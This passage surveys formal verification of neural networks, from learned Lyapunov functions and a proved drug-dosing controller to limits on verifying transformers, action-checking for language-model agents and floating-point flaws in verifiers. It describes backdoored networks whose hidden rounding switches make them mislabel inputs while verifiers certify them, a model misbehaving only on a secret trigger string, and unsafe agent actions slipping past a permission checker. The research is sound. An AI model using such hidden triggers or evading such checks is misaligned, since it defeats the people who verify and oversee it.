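The first term is the rate at which B changes. The function α is increasing and α(0) = 0, so B may decrease deep inside C but not at the edge, where B(x) = 0. This means the system cannot leave C. The condition only requires that a safe action exists. Showing that a particular network is safe therefore requires checking the condition with the action the network outputs, or adding a filter that replaces unsafe actions.

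Finding V or B used to take an expert with a good guess. Researchers now often train a second network to be that function, in a loop called *counterexample-guided synthesis*:

1. Train the candidate function, and usually the controller too, on sampled states, with a loss that penalises violations of the conditions.
2. Search for states that violate the conditions with a fast gradient-based attack, and add them to the training data.
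3. When the attack finds nothing more, give the candidate to a sound verifier.
4. If the verifier proves the conditions, stop. Otherwise, return its counterexamples to the training data and go back to the first step.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive but surprisingly effective. However unreliable the learner is, a bad candidate only wastes time, because the verifier rejects it. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the verifier is an SMT solver. A further check covers the states near the target, and a candidate that fails either check goes back to training.

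Starting the loop with random weights in both networks often fails, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate a classical one designed for a linear approximation of the system. They also use an architecture for V that guarantees V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 for all other x, whatever the weights are, so the verifier only has to check the third condition.

### How far learned functions reach

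Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested two systems with two state variables each, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path. Their controllers have 177 parameters, and their learned Lyapunov functions have between 321 and 342. Training and verification together took between about 2 and 6 minutes on average, depending on the architecture. The architecture that certified the largest region for the pendulum needed only one round with the verifier in every run, while others needed between five and nine on average.

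A learned function did not always certify a larger region than a formula. For the pendulum, the best network's certified region was about 2.5 times as large as a quadratic formula's. On the path-following task, after the researchers extended both regions as far as the verifier allowed, the formula's region was 2.3 times as large as the network's.

The cost rises steeply with the number of state variables. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extended α,β-CROWN to continuous-time systems and ran it on systems of different sizes:

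| System | State variables | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small systems | 2 | proved | 3 to 4 seconds each |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | proved | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a plane | 6 | proved in part | 58 hours |
| Drone moving in space | 12 | not proved | – |

The SMT solver dReal, which earlier work relied on, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours on the two-variable systems and returned no answer for the pole on a cart. For the six-variable drone, Li and colleagues proved that the drone never leaves a certain set of states once inside it, but not that it settles at the target.

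More than a million simulated runs of the twelve-variable drone all settled. If the runs were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million would fail. Yet a longer attack often still found states where the Lyapunov condition was false. Such states mean that this Lyapunov function V cannot prove the controller safe, but the controller may still be safe, because a run can settle even if V rises briefly on the way. In ARCH-COMP, CORA verified a different twelve-variable drone controller in 33 seconds, but only for 5 seconds of flight.

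One reason for the difficulty is that the continuous-time condition multiplies the slope of V by the motion of the system, and linear bounds handle products badly. Vertovec and colleagues bound each product with *McCormick relaxation*. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) is never negative, and expanding it gives

$$ab \;\ge\; a_0 b + a\,b_0 - a_0 b_0$$

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. The verifier tightens the bound by splitting the state space further wherever the proof fails. Vertovec and colleagues report that this approach handles larger barrier networks than SMT solvers can.

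Wind and other disturbances make the condition harder to satisfy. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) requires V to fall even when a disturbance of limited size pushes in the worst direction. Close to the target, even a small push can outweigh the controller, so the paper requires this only outside a small ball around the target. This shows only that the system ends up near the target and stays near it.

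Most verifiers make a similar exception even without disturbances. They leave out a small neighbourhood around the target, because the decrease in V shrinks to zero there and small errors in the bounds would hide it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that their result therefore does not prove that the system converges to the target itself. Li and colleagues describe a more serious problem in two earlier methods. The controllers in those methods did not keep the system at rest at the target, so the claimed guarantee of convergence was unsound.

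### Dividing the proof between a solver and a proof assistant

A third approach keeps the network out of the reasoning about physics altogether. Daggitt and colleagues write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it and W is the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole, one finds a static property ψ of the network and proves two statements:

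$$\psi(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall f.\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi\big(W(S(f))\big)$$

The safety proof can be split into two parts. A network verifier proves that the network has a property ψ, and a second proof shows that any controller f with property ψ keeps the system safe. The second proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so a person can write it in a proof assistant with ordinary mathematics, including induction over an unlimited number of steps. If someone retrains the network, only the first proof has to run again.

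Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had already divided the work in this way in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). They start from a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state. KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion, can prove that any controller obeying the envelope is safe forever. The envelope then becomes the network's specification, ψ. Control theorists have published many such results, so ψ may not have to be invented from scratch. For a vertical collision-avoidance system like the one in ARCH-COMP, Teuber and colleagues proved safety without a time limit in some scenarios and listed the regions containing counterexamples in others. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) covers neural networks that control cars.

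Daggitt and colleagues point out a weakness in the 2024 work. The network verifier and KeYmaera X each proved a statement, but the argument that the two statements fit together existed only on paper. A mismatch in units or input order could invalidate the argument without either tool reporting an error.

Their own framework, *Vehicle*, is meant to prevent this. The user writes ψ once, in a small dedicated language. Vehicle translates it into a loss for training the network, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a file for a proof assistant (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle or the industrial prover Imandra).

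In the proof assistant, the network appears as a function with no visible contents, together with the statement that it satisfies ψ. Rocq accepts that statement as an axiom, so its kernel does not check Marabou's work. A mistake in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore make the final theorem false. Daggitt and colleagues accept this risk because putting the trained network inside the proof assistant seems impractical. Earlier attempts to do so supported only three kinds of operation and were slow to check.

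### The crosswind car for all time

For the crosswind car, ψ says that the controller stays close to the good rule c(s′, s) = s − 2s′:

$$|s'| \le 3.25 \ \text{ and } \ |s| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |c(s', s) + 2s' - s| < 1.25$$

This property involves two inputs, one output and only linear arithmetic, so a network verifier can check it easily. It also rules out the bad controller c(s′, s) = −s′, for which the expression equals s′ − s, which is 6 when s′ = 3 and s = −3.

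To see why ψ keeps the car on the road, let e be the controller's deviation from the good rule, so that c(s′, s) = −2s′ + s + e and e is smaller than 1.25 in size. The next position is the current position plus the new velocity and the new wind:

$$p'' = p' + \big(v + c(s', s)\big) + (w' + \delta)$$

The previous step moved the car by v + w′, so v + w′ = p′ − p. Substituting this and the formula for c gives

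$$p'' = 2p' - p - 2s' + s + e + \delta$$

Each reading is a position plus an error, s′ = p′ + ε′ and s = p + ε. The positions cancel, which leaves

$$p'' = -2\varepsilon' + \varepsilon + e + \delta$$

The size of p″ is therefore less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. The car is still on the road, and because the next reading is off by at most 0.25, its size is less than 3.25.

That last fact completes the induction. Property ψ covers only readings up to 3.25, and the calculation shows that if the last two readings are in this range, the next one is too. The first reading is 0. After one step, the car has moved by at most 1, so the second reading is at most 1.25. Every later position is therefore within 3 units of the centre, however long the car drives.

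Old errors don't accumulate because the formula for p″ contains no earlier position. The proof also works when the wind has no limit. A wind that rises by 1 at every step eventually exceeds any bound, and the car's velocity has to grow to offset it. The set of reachable states then grows forever, so reachability analysis never arrives at a final set. The induction still works because it uses only the sum of the wind and the velocity, which stays small.

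In this calculation, the network's allowance of 1.25 is what remains of the road's 3 units after subtracting 1 for the wind and 0.75 for the sensor. If the sensor error could reach 0.35, the allowance would drop to 0.95, and ψ would have to cover readings up to 3.35. None of the tools proposes ψ, so someone has to work out these limits. A poor choice makes one of the two proofs impossible, because a ψ that is too weak does not imply safety, and no trained network satisfies one that is too strong.

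Daggitt and colleagues carried out this proof in all four proof assistants. The proof needs no calculus because the car moves in discrete jumps, but proofs about most physical systems do need it.

### A drug-dosing device

Their second case is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network reads the drug's concentration in the patient's blood, along with temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses the next dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit. After a single dose D, it follows a standard curve that rises and then falls:

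$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

Here V_d is the blood volume, and k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The curve peaks at t = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e), and the curves for doses given at different times add up.

The property ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose stays within the limit. If the limit is 20 and the concentration is 15, the network may choose any dose whose peak is at most 5. The proof is by induction on the number of doses, and it assumes that each dose has passed its peak before the next is given. The concentration from earlier doses can then only fall, and the new dose adds at most its peak, so the total stays within the limit.

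The work was divided as follows:

| Part | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
| Model of the drug in the body | People |
| Safety theorem and ψ | People |
| Network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons | Training, with ψ as part of the loss |
| Proof that the network satisfies ψ | Marabou |
| Translation of ψ into Rocq | Vehicle |
| Proof that ψ prevents an overdose | People, in about 1,200 lines of Rocq |
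| Numerical inequalities inside that proof | Automatic tactics, called about 35 times |

The hand-written part relied on a large existing calculus library in Rocq, but the team still had to add to it. For example, the library had no rule for differentiating the larger of two functions. The team proved one and added it to the library, so later projects can reuse it. Agda has no comparable library, so the same proof there would have to start with the real numbers.

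The peak time can be irrational, and a network verifier cannot work with it exactly. The specification therefore uses rounded lower and upper bounds for the two exponentials, and a proof in Rocq shows that the true values lie between them. Combining two tools typically requires this kind of connecting work, which here took someone who understood both the verifier and Rocq.

The theorem covers only overdoses, so a network that always gave a dose of zero would satisfy ψ without treating anyone. The proof also assumes that the patient's body follows the curve. Daggitt and colleagues call this model simplistic because it treats the body as a single volume of blood. No proof about the network can show whether the physical model is right. The 1,200 lines of proof are a smaller obstacle, because language models can increasingly write such proofs once people have stated the theorem.

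## What can be proved about transformers and language models

The vancomycin network reads five numbers and returns one, whereas a language model reads thousands of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and returns text. Two separate obstacles make it hard to prove anything similar about a language model. Verifiers cannot yet compute useful bounds through large *transformers*, the type of network behind nearly all language models, and most of what people want from a language model has no formal specification.

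### Why attention is harder to bound than ReLU

Transformers differ from the networks so far in using *attention*, which moves information between tokens. For each token i, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then returns a weighted average of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

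Here d is the length of each query and key. The formula on the right is the *softmax*, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

A ReLU network multiplies its neurons' values only by fixed weights, which is a linear operation and needs no relaxation. Attention multiplies queries by keys and then attention weights by values, and all of these depend on the input. The exponential and the division in the softmax are also nonlinear.

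Suppose softmax attention is applied to two tokens whose values and scores are both x and −x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The output is x·tanh(x), which stays between 0 and about 0.76. Interval propagation gives each weight a range of 0.12 to 0.88 and each value a range of −1 to 1, so it only shows that the output lies between −1.76 and 1.76. This bound is loose because interval propagation does not track that the weights add up to 1, which would keep the output between −1 and 1, or that the larger weight always falls on the positive value.

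Linear limits keep some of these relations, but they fit attention less closely than they fit a ReLU. The table shows the largest gap between each operation and its tightest linear upper limits, when every variable has the stated range:

| Operation | Gap on [−2, 2] | Gap on [−4, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 1 | 2 |
| Product a·b | 4 | 16 |
| Exponential of z | 3.0 | 33.6 |

Loose ranges in one layer of a transformer widen the ranges in the next layer more than they would in a ReLU network. Rewriting the softmax in terms of differences between scores reduces the problem, but each attention weight still depends on every score.

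Splitting into cases also helps less with products than with ReLUs. Once a verifier fixes a ReLU as on or off, that neuron is exactly linear. Halving the ranges of both factors in a product creates four cases and reduces the largest gap from 4 to 1, but further splitting never removes it entirely.

### Results on small vision transformers

The α,β-CROWN team extended branch and bound to operations like these and proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark. The benchmark uses two *vision transformers*, which cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. One has two layers and cuts a 32-by-32-pixel photograph into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Each has roughly 70,000 parameters and labels about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. Tools have 100 seconds per image to determine whether the label can change when every pixel value can change by up to 1/255.

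To make verification feasible, the researchers kept the networks small and replaced *layer normalisation* with *batch normalisation*. Layer normalisation divides each token's numbers by their spread, which depends on the input. Batch normalisation rescales them by constants fixed during training, so it is linear and adds no error.

The benchmark has 200 properties. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues report how many the leading tools proved:

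| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | – | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 123 |
| Vibecheck | – | 111 |
| PyRAT | 83 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 67 | 63 |

ACT's perfect score is open to doubt. The proposers had removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and no tool refuted any of the 200 properties. A program that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 200. On the SAT ReLU benchmark, ACT proved only one of the 50 true properties, and across the main track it gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

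Similarly, NNV had reported proofs for 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 properties the year before, while α,β-CROWN proved 100. When the organisers accepted counterexamples within a small rounding tolerance, 19 of NNV's 190 answers counted as wrong. The errors could be detected because the benchmark includes, by design, some images with counterexamples.

Without ACT, the best result is 123 out of 200, about the same as in 2025. α,β-CROWN solves a larger share of the CIFAR-100 instances, whose networks have more than 30 times as many parameters.

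Transformers, like other networks, are easier to verify when few inputs vary. Another contest benchmark consists of image generators, some of which contain vision transformers. The generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. Three tools solved all 21 instances in 2025.

A language model has many inputs and many tokens. One attention operation computes weights for 256 pairs with 16 patches and about 500,000 pairs with 1,000 tokens, even though each token uses only itself and the tokens before it. Large models repeat this operation many times in every layer.

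### What no verifier can do

Better relaxations would not make the general problem easy, because verifying transformers is NP-hard. A transformer normally has a feed-forward network after each attention step. If that network uses ReLUs and the attention step contributes nothing, verifying the transformer amounts to verifying a ReLU network, which is already NP-hard.

Whether an algorithm can settle every verification question depends on the assumptions. If the vocabulary is fixed and prompts have a maximum length, the number of prompts is finite, so a computer could in principle run them all. In practice, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts, which is too many to run.

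Without limits on length and precision, it is undecidable whether a transformer will ever write a given word. An idealised transformer that computes with exact numbers and can write without end can simulate any computer program. An algorithm that always determined whether such a model ever writes a given word could therefore also determine whether any program ever halts, which is impossible. Deployed models have limited length and precision, so this result does not apply to them directly.

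### Proving accuracy by understanding the model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took a different approach. They first worked out how a small transformer does its task, and then used this understanding to shorten the proof. Their property is a lower bound b on accuracy:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x) \text{ is correct}\big] \ge b$$

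D is the distribution of inputs. Unlike a property that must hold for every input, this one allows some wrong answers.

The task, Max-of-K, is to return the largest of K numbers between 0 and 63. In the main experiment K is 4, which gives 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, few enough to test a model on all of them and compare each proved bound with the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starting points. Each has one attention layer and no feed-forward network, and on average they answer 99.92% of sequences correctly.

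The models give more weight to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the sequence 5, 9, 12, 10, the 12 gets about 90% of the weight, the 10 about 8% and the 9 about 2%. The model then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, so its answer is 12.

Each proof has two parts. A program reads the model's weights and computes b. A mathematical argument, which people write once, shows that for any weights, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. Applying the proof to another model only requires running the program again, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does. They built 102 such programs. The table shows five of them, with accuracy bounds averaged over the 151 models:

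| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with one component simplified crudely | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof is named for its computation, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on the fact that, roughly, a one-layer attention model that answers correctly on certain simple sequences also answers correctly on mixtures of them. To cover 3, 7, 12, 10, the program checks simpler sequences such as 3, 3, 12, 10 and 7, 7, 12, 10. If the sequences had 10 numbers instead of 4, the program would do about 6 times as much work, while testing every sequence would take about 69 billion times as many runs.

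The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that larger numbers get more weight. They group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case among them, which saves computation but loses precision.

The trick for sums recovers some of that precision. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f = y, g = −y and y is either 0 or 10. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, although the sum is always 0. The trick moves the part of g that depends on y into f before minimising, which gives the correct minimum, 0.

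Gross and colleagues identify *structureless errors* as a key obstacle to scaling. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and a very simple approximation of the product has only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately saves more work, but the proof must then allow for the four small errors combining in the worst possible way. This makes the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound useless.

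When many errors add up, the worst-case total can be much larger than the typical one. If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is usually within 200 of zero, but the worst case is 10,000. Proving a tighter bound for a particular network requires a reason why its errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, understandable reason exists. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, which would not be proofs.

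The method also depends on experts who can interpret networks. The researchers worked out the mechanism from one model, then confirmed it in the other 150. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, partly, they believe, because they did not understand how the model copies.

Later studies cover another small task, modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proves how a ReLU network performs it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks almost surely reach perfect accuracy on it as the number of neurons grows without limit. The researchers constructed these idealised networks by formula, so the theorem does not certify any trained network.

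### Certifying which parts of a network matter

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate part of the work of understanding a network. A *circuit* is a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by fixing everything outside it to constant values and comparing it with the full network on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the two agree throughout a region Z:

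$$\forall z \in Z:\; \| f_C(z) - f(z) \| \le \delta$$

The full network is f, the circuit is f_C, and the allowed difference between their outputs is δ. A combined network feeds the same input to both, and α,β-CROWN bounds how much their outputs differ. A second guarantee covers every value that the parts outside the circuit can take when the input varies over a region, so it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of constants.

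To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the verifier proves that the remaining ones still agree with the whole network. The result may not be the smallest possible circuit. Suppose three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with *exclusive or*, so that the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one component changes the result, so the algorithm keeps all three, even though removing both copies of x₁ together would change nothing. Stronger guarantees that the circuit is small need more calls to the verifier. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the network's size for the weakest guarantee, and with the square of the size for a stronger one.

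The experiments used standard vision models from the verification literature. Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to the input could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the full model. A certified circuit narrows down which parts of the model to study, but someone still has to work out what it computes before writing a compact proof about it.

### Guarantees with 95% confidence

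Sampling works for language models of any size, because it only requires running the model. A tester draws n prompts at random from a distribution D and judges each answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n answers pass is

$$(1 - p)^n \le e^{-pn}$$

If a model's failure rate were 3/n or more, the chance of it passing n independently drawn prompts without a failure would be at most 5%. After n passes, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million prompts without a failure.

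This guarantee is much weaker than a proof over all inputs. A service that answers a billion prompts a day with a failure rate just under one in a million could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. The guarantee also covers only prompts drawn from D, but an attacker searches for prompts that ordinary users would never send. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret string of eight letters, a random string of that length matches it about once in 209 billion tries. Finally, at 95% confidence, the method can produce a false limit in up to one test in 20.

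Compact proofs have no sampling error, but like sampling, they only bound average accuracy. The cubic proof for Max-of-4 establishes an accuracy of at least 95.31%, which leaves about 787,000 sequences without a guarantee. Sampling can give a tighter bound. Eight mistakes in 10,000 random sequences would show with 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 99.8%. Neither result is enough if an opponent chooses the input.

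Some network verifiers also offer statistical guarantees. NNV includes a method based on *conformal prediction*, which uses sample runs to estimate the range of a network's outputs. Its developers say the method scales better to large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

### Trying to formalise "never gives harmful advice"

Suppose these computational limits disappeared, and someone wanted to prove that a model never gives harmful advice. The usual specification would require that for every prompt x in a set X, the answer f(x) is in Y, the set of answers without harmful advice. X is easy to define, for example as every prompt up to some length.

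The first difficulty is that a language model's output is random. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program then samples the next token. The softmax that produces these probabilities never gives exactly zero, so in principle the model can write any text, including harmful text. The property "the model never writes harmful text" is therefore false unless the program excludes unlikely tokens. If it doesn't, the property has to limit the probability of a harmful answer instead.

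The set Y is a more serious problem because nobody has defined harmless advice. Four grams of paracetamol a day is a common maximum for healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone with liver disease. A definition based only on the text would miss this difference, because both people could type the same question and get the same answer.

One could define Y as all answers that a second network classifies as harmless. This makes the property precise, but a proof would show only that the second network classifies the first network's answers as harmless. Any harmful answer that the second network misclassified would count as acceptable.

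The contest benchmark safeNLP shows how much narrower a property can become once it is formal. Its proposers wanted to address harmful medical advice, as well as the EU's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are not human when asked. They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They took sentences from two existing datasets, one about medical queries and one about whether the user is talking to a robot, and divided each into two classes.
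2. They used Sentence-BERT, an existing language model, to represent sentences as lists of numbers, and trained a small network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons to tell the classes apart.
3. For each sentence in the positive class, they generated variants with changed characters, changed words or different phrasing, and found the smallest box containing the resulting points.
4. The property requires the small network to assign every point in that box to the positive class.

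A proof covers only the small network, not Sentence-BERT, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no user could produce. α,β-CROWN refuted more than half of these properties in 2026. None of the properties concerns the advice a chatbot gives. One proposed use of verified classifiers is to screen the inputs to larger systems.

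### Properties that can be stated

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes *semantic* verification, which would show that an answer is right about the world, from *computational* verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification. Its framework attempts only the second, treating the language model as an untrusted source and verifying the computations around it.

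The form of a model's output is one property that people can state exactly. Before the model writes each token, a program can set to zero the probability of every token that would break a given grammar. The output will follow the grammar whatever the model's weights are, provided that the program is correct and the length limit does not cut the output short. For example, the grammar might allow only a whole number from 0 to 500 as a dose in milligrams, though that dose may still be wrong for the patient.

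Actions are another suitable target. A language model working as an *agent* sends structured requests, known as *tool calls*, to do things such as delete a file. A program can check each request before carrying it out. If s is the state of the system at that moment, the property is

$$\text{executed}(a, s) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{permitted}(a, s)$$

A rule might allow deletion only inside a temporary folder. The proof is about the program that checks actions against the rule, so it stays valid when someone replaces the model.

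Koomullil tested this approach on file operations in an isolated environment, using the proof assistant Lean to check the conditions. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, short of his 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden text patterns. The remaining third got through because the rules did not cover them, so the system can satisfy its formal property and still carry out unsafe actions. He could see from the log which conditions he would have to extend. The system blocked none of the harmless deletions and similar actions in the test.

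Some of his other checks come closer to judging the content of an answer. One splits an answer into separate claims, compares them with retrieved documents and blocks the answer if the documents contradict too much of it. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it caught every contradiction he inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. But the check uses a machine-learning model to determine whether a document contradicts a claim, so the guarantee depends on that model being right. The check also cannot catch an error that the retrieved documents share.

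Rules about single actions can miss harmful combinations. An agent may have good reasons to read a private file and to send an email, but doing both can leak the file. A rule could forbid all emails after the agent has read a private file. Such a rule is easy to state and check, but it would block many harmless emails, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

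## Checking that the result holds for the deployed network

A property that a verifier reports as proved can still fail in the deployed system. The proof is about a mathematical function, but an aircraft or hospital runs a program that approximates this function on particular hardware, often after someone has converted the network to another format. The verifier may also contain bugs.

### How rounding changes a network

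Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers commonly run networks in a 32-bit floating-point format. This format keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect. The order of operations then matters:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

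In exact arithmetic both results are 1. A neuron that adds these three numbers may output 0 or 1, depending on the order in which the hardware and software add them. In 64-bit arithmetic both orders give 1, but the same problem appears with larger numbers.

Trained networks do not normally contain weights like these, but small rounding errors can add up over thousands of operations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these errors can invalidate a proof. They trained one classifier for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, and took 32 images for each that the verifier MIPVerify had certified as robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then used MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brought another class's score closest to the correct class's score. They then made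 tiny random changes to the pixels, within the allowed range, until rounding errors changed the predicted class.

They tried this on five standard ways of computing the same network, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, for a total of 320 attempts. Of these, 82 produced a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had "proved". The success rate was highest for the Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, at 32 of 64 attempts.

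These counterexamples come from images that Jia and Rinard had deliberately moved to the edge of what MIPVerify could certify. Their random changes overturned score leads of at most 0.00032. CROWN, whose looser bounds leave some slack, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. A comfortable margin is therefore useful protection for an ordinary trained network, but it does not prove that the certified result holds once the network is deployed.

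A margin does not protect against someone who can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard also built a network with a neuron that CROWN proved was always off. Rounding could turn it on just enough to change the predicted class. Multiplying the scores by ten million then brought the tiny difference between them up to an ordinary size.

### Networks with hidden switches

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used rounding to hide a switch in a digit classifier. One neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They connected it so that one value has no effect on the classifier and the other makes it mislabel images. One version labels 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

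Three other versions react to the order of additions. The first of them, run in PyTorch on a GPU, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations:

| What triggers the wrong labels | Triggered in the deployments tested? | Configurations that gave false proofs |
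|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit precision | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | No | 10 of 10 |

Several of these verifiers allow for rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This can still fail if the deployed network adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. Take the sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. If the verifier adds from left to right, the first addition gives a range from 100,000,000 to 100,000,008, and the final range is 0 to 8, which includes both possible outputs, 0 and 1. If it subtracts first, every step is exact and the range contains only 1. A deployed network that adds from left to right then outputs 0, which is outside the range that the verifier proved.

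Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are safe if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of addition as the deployed program. The program must therefore always add in the same order, but programs on parallel hardware often don't. Covering every possible order would require finding the one that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

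Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed steps. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the accumulated error is below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. Researchers have done less work on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

An organisation that trains its own network mainly has to worry about properties that hold by a very small margin. An organisation that accepts an outside supplier's network because a verifier approved it also has to consider hidden switches.

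### When the verifier receives a different network

Developers often train a network in PyTorch, a programming library, and convert it to the ONNX format for the verifier. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how this conversion can change what the network computes. One conversion method runs the network on a sample input and records the operations. If the program has branches, this method records only the branch that the sample followed.

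Suppose a program brightens a picture before classifying it whenever the average brightness is below 0.2. If the developer converts the program to ONNX using a bright example picture, the ONNX file leaves out the brightening step. A verifier could then prove that the network in the file is robust on dark pictures, but the proof would not cover the original program, which brightens them first.

Other mistakes produce output of the right shape with the wrong values. Suppose a classifier with ten classes processes ten pictures at a time, producing a 10-by-10 table of scores. It should add a separate constant to each class's scores. If the conversion confuses rows with columns, the network adds a separate constant to each picture's scores instead, and there is no error message because the sizes still match. ONNX also has several versions of its operations, so a file's meaning can depend on which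 version a tool assumes.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by deploying the same ONNX file they verified. Otherwise, they can run the original and the converted network on many inputs and compare the outputs. This test can miss a branch that few inputs trigger.

### Bugs in the verifiers

Testing a verifier is difficult because nobody knows the right answer to most hard problems. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers by training 26 small networks to mislabel chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then ran strong attacks, one with 1,000 random starting points, and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks missed. This left 206 properties known to be false, so a verifier that reports any of them as proven has a bug.

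α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on neurons, each proved the same ten false properties. All ten concerned networks with average pooling, an operation that replaces blocks of neighbouring values with their averages. Both verifiers used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the distance between blocks always equals the block size. When this was not true, the library computed bounds for a different operation without giving a warning. Its developers have since fixed the error.

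The 2023 version of Marabou incorrectly verified all ten false properties of one network and 19 of the 20 false properties of two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with the optimiser Gurobi, but the cause is still unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could process the vision transformers.

These results make agreement between tools weaker evidence that an answer is correct. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on all ten false proofs because they shared the faulty code. Comparing tools also reveals a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 contest, Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer benchmark, and no tool could refute any of them. The organisers later found the proofs unsound, according to Zhou and colleagues.

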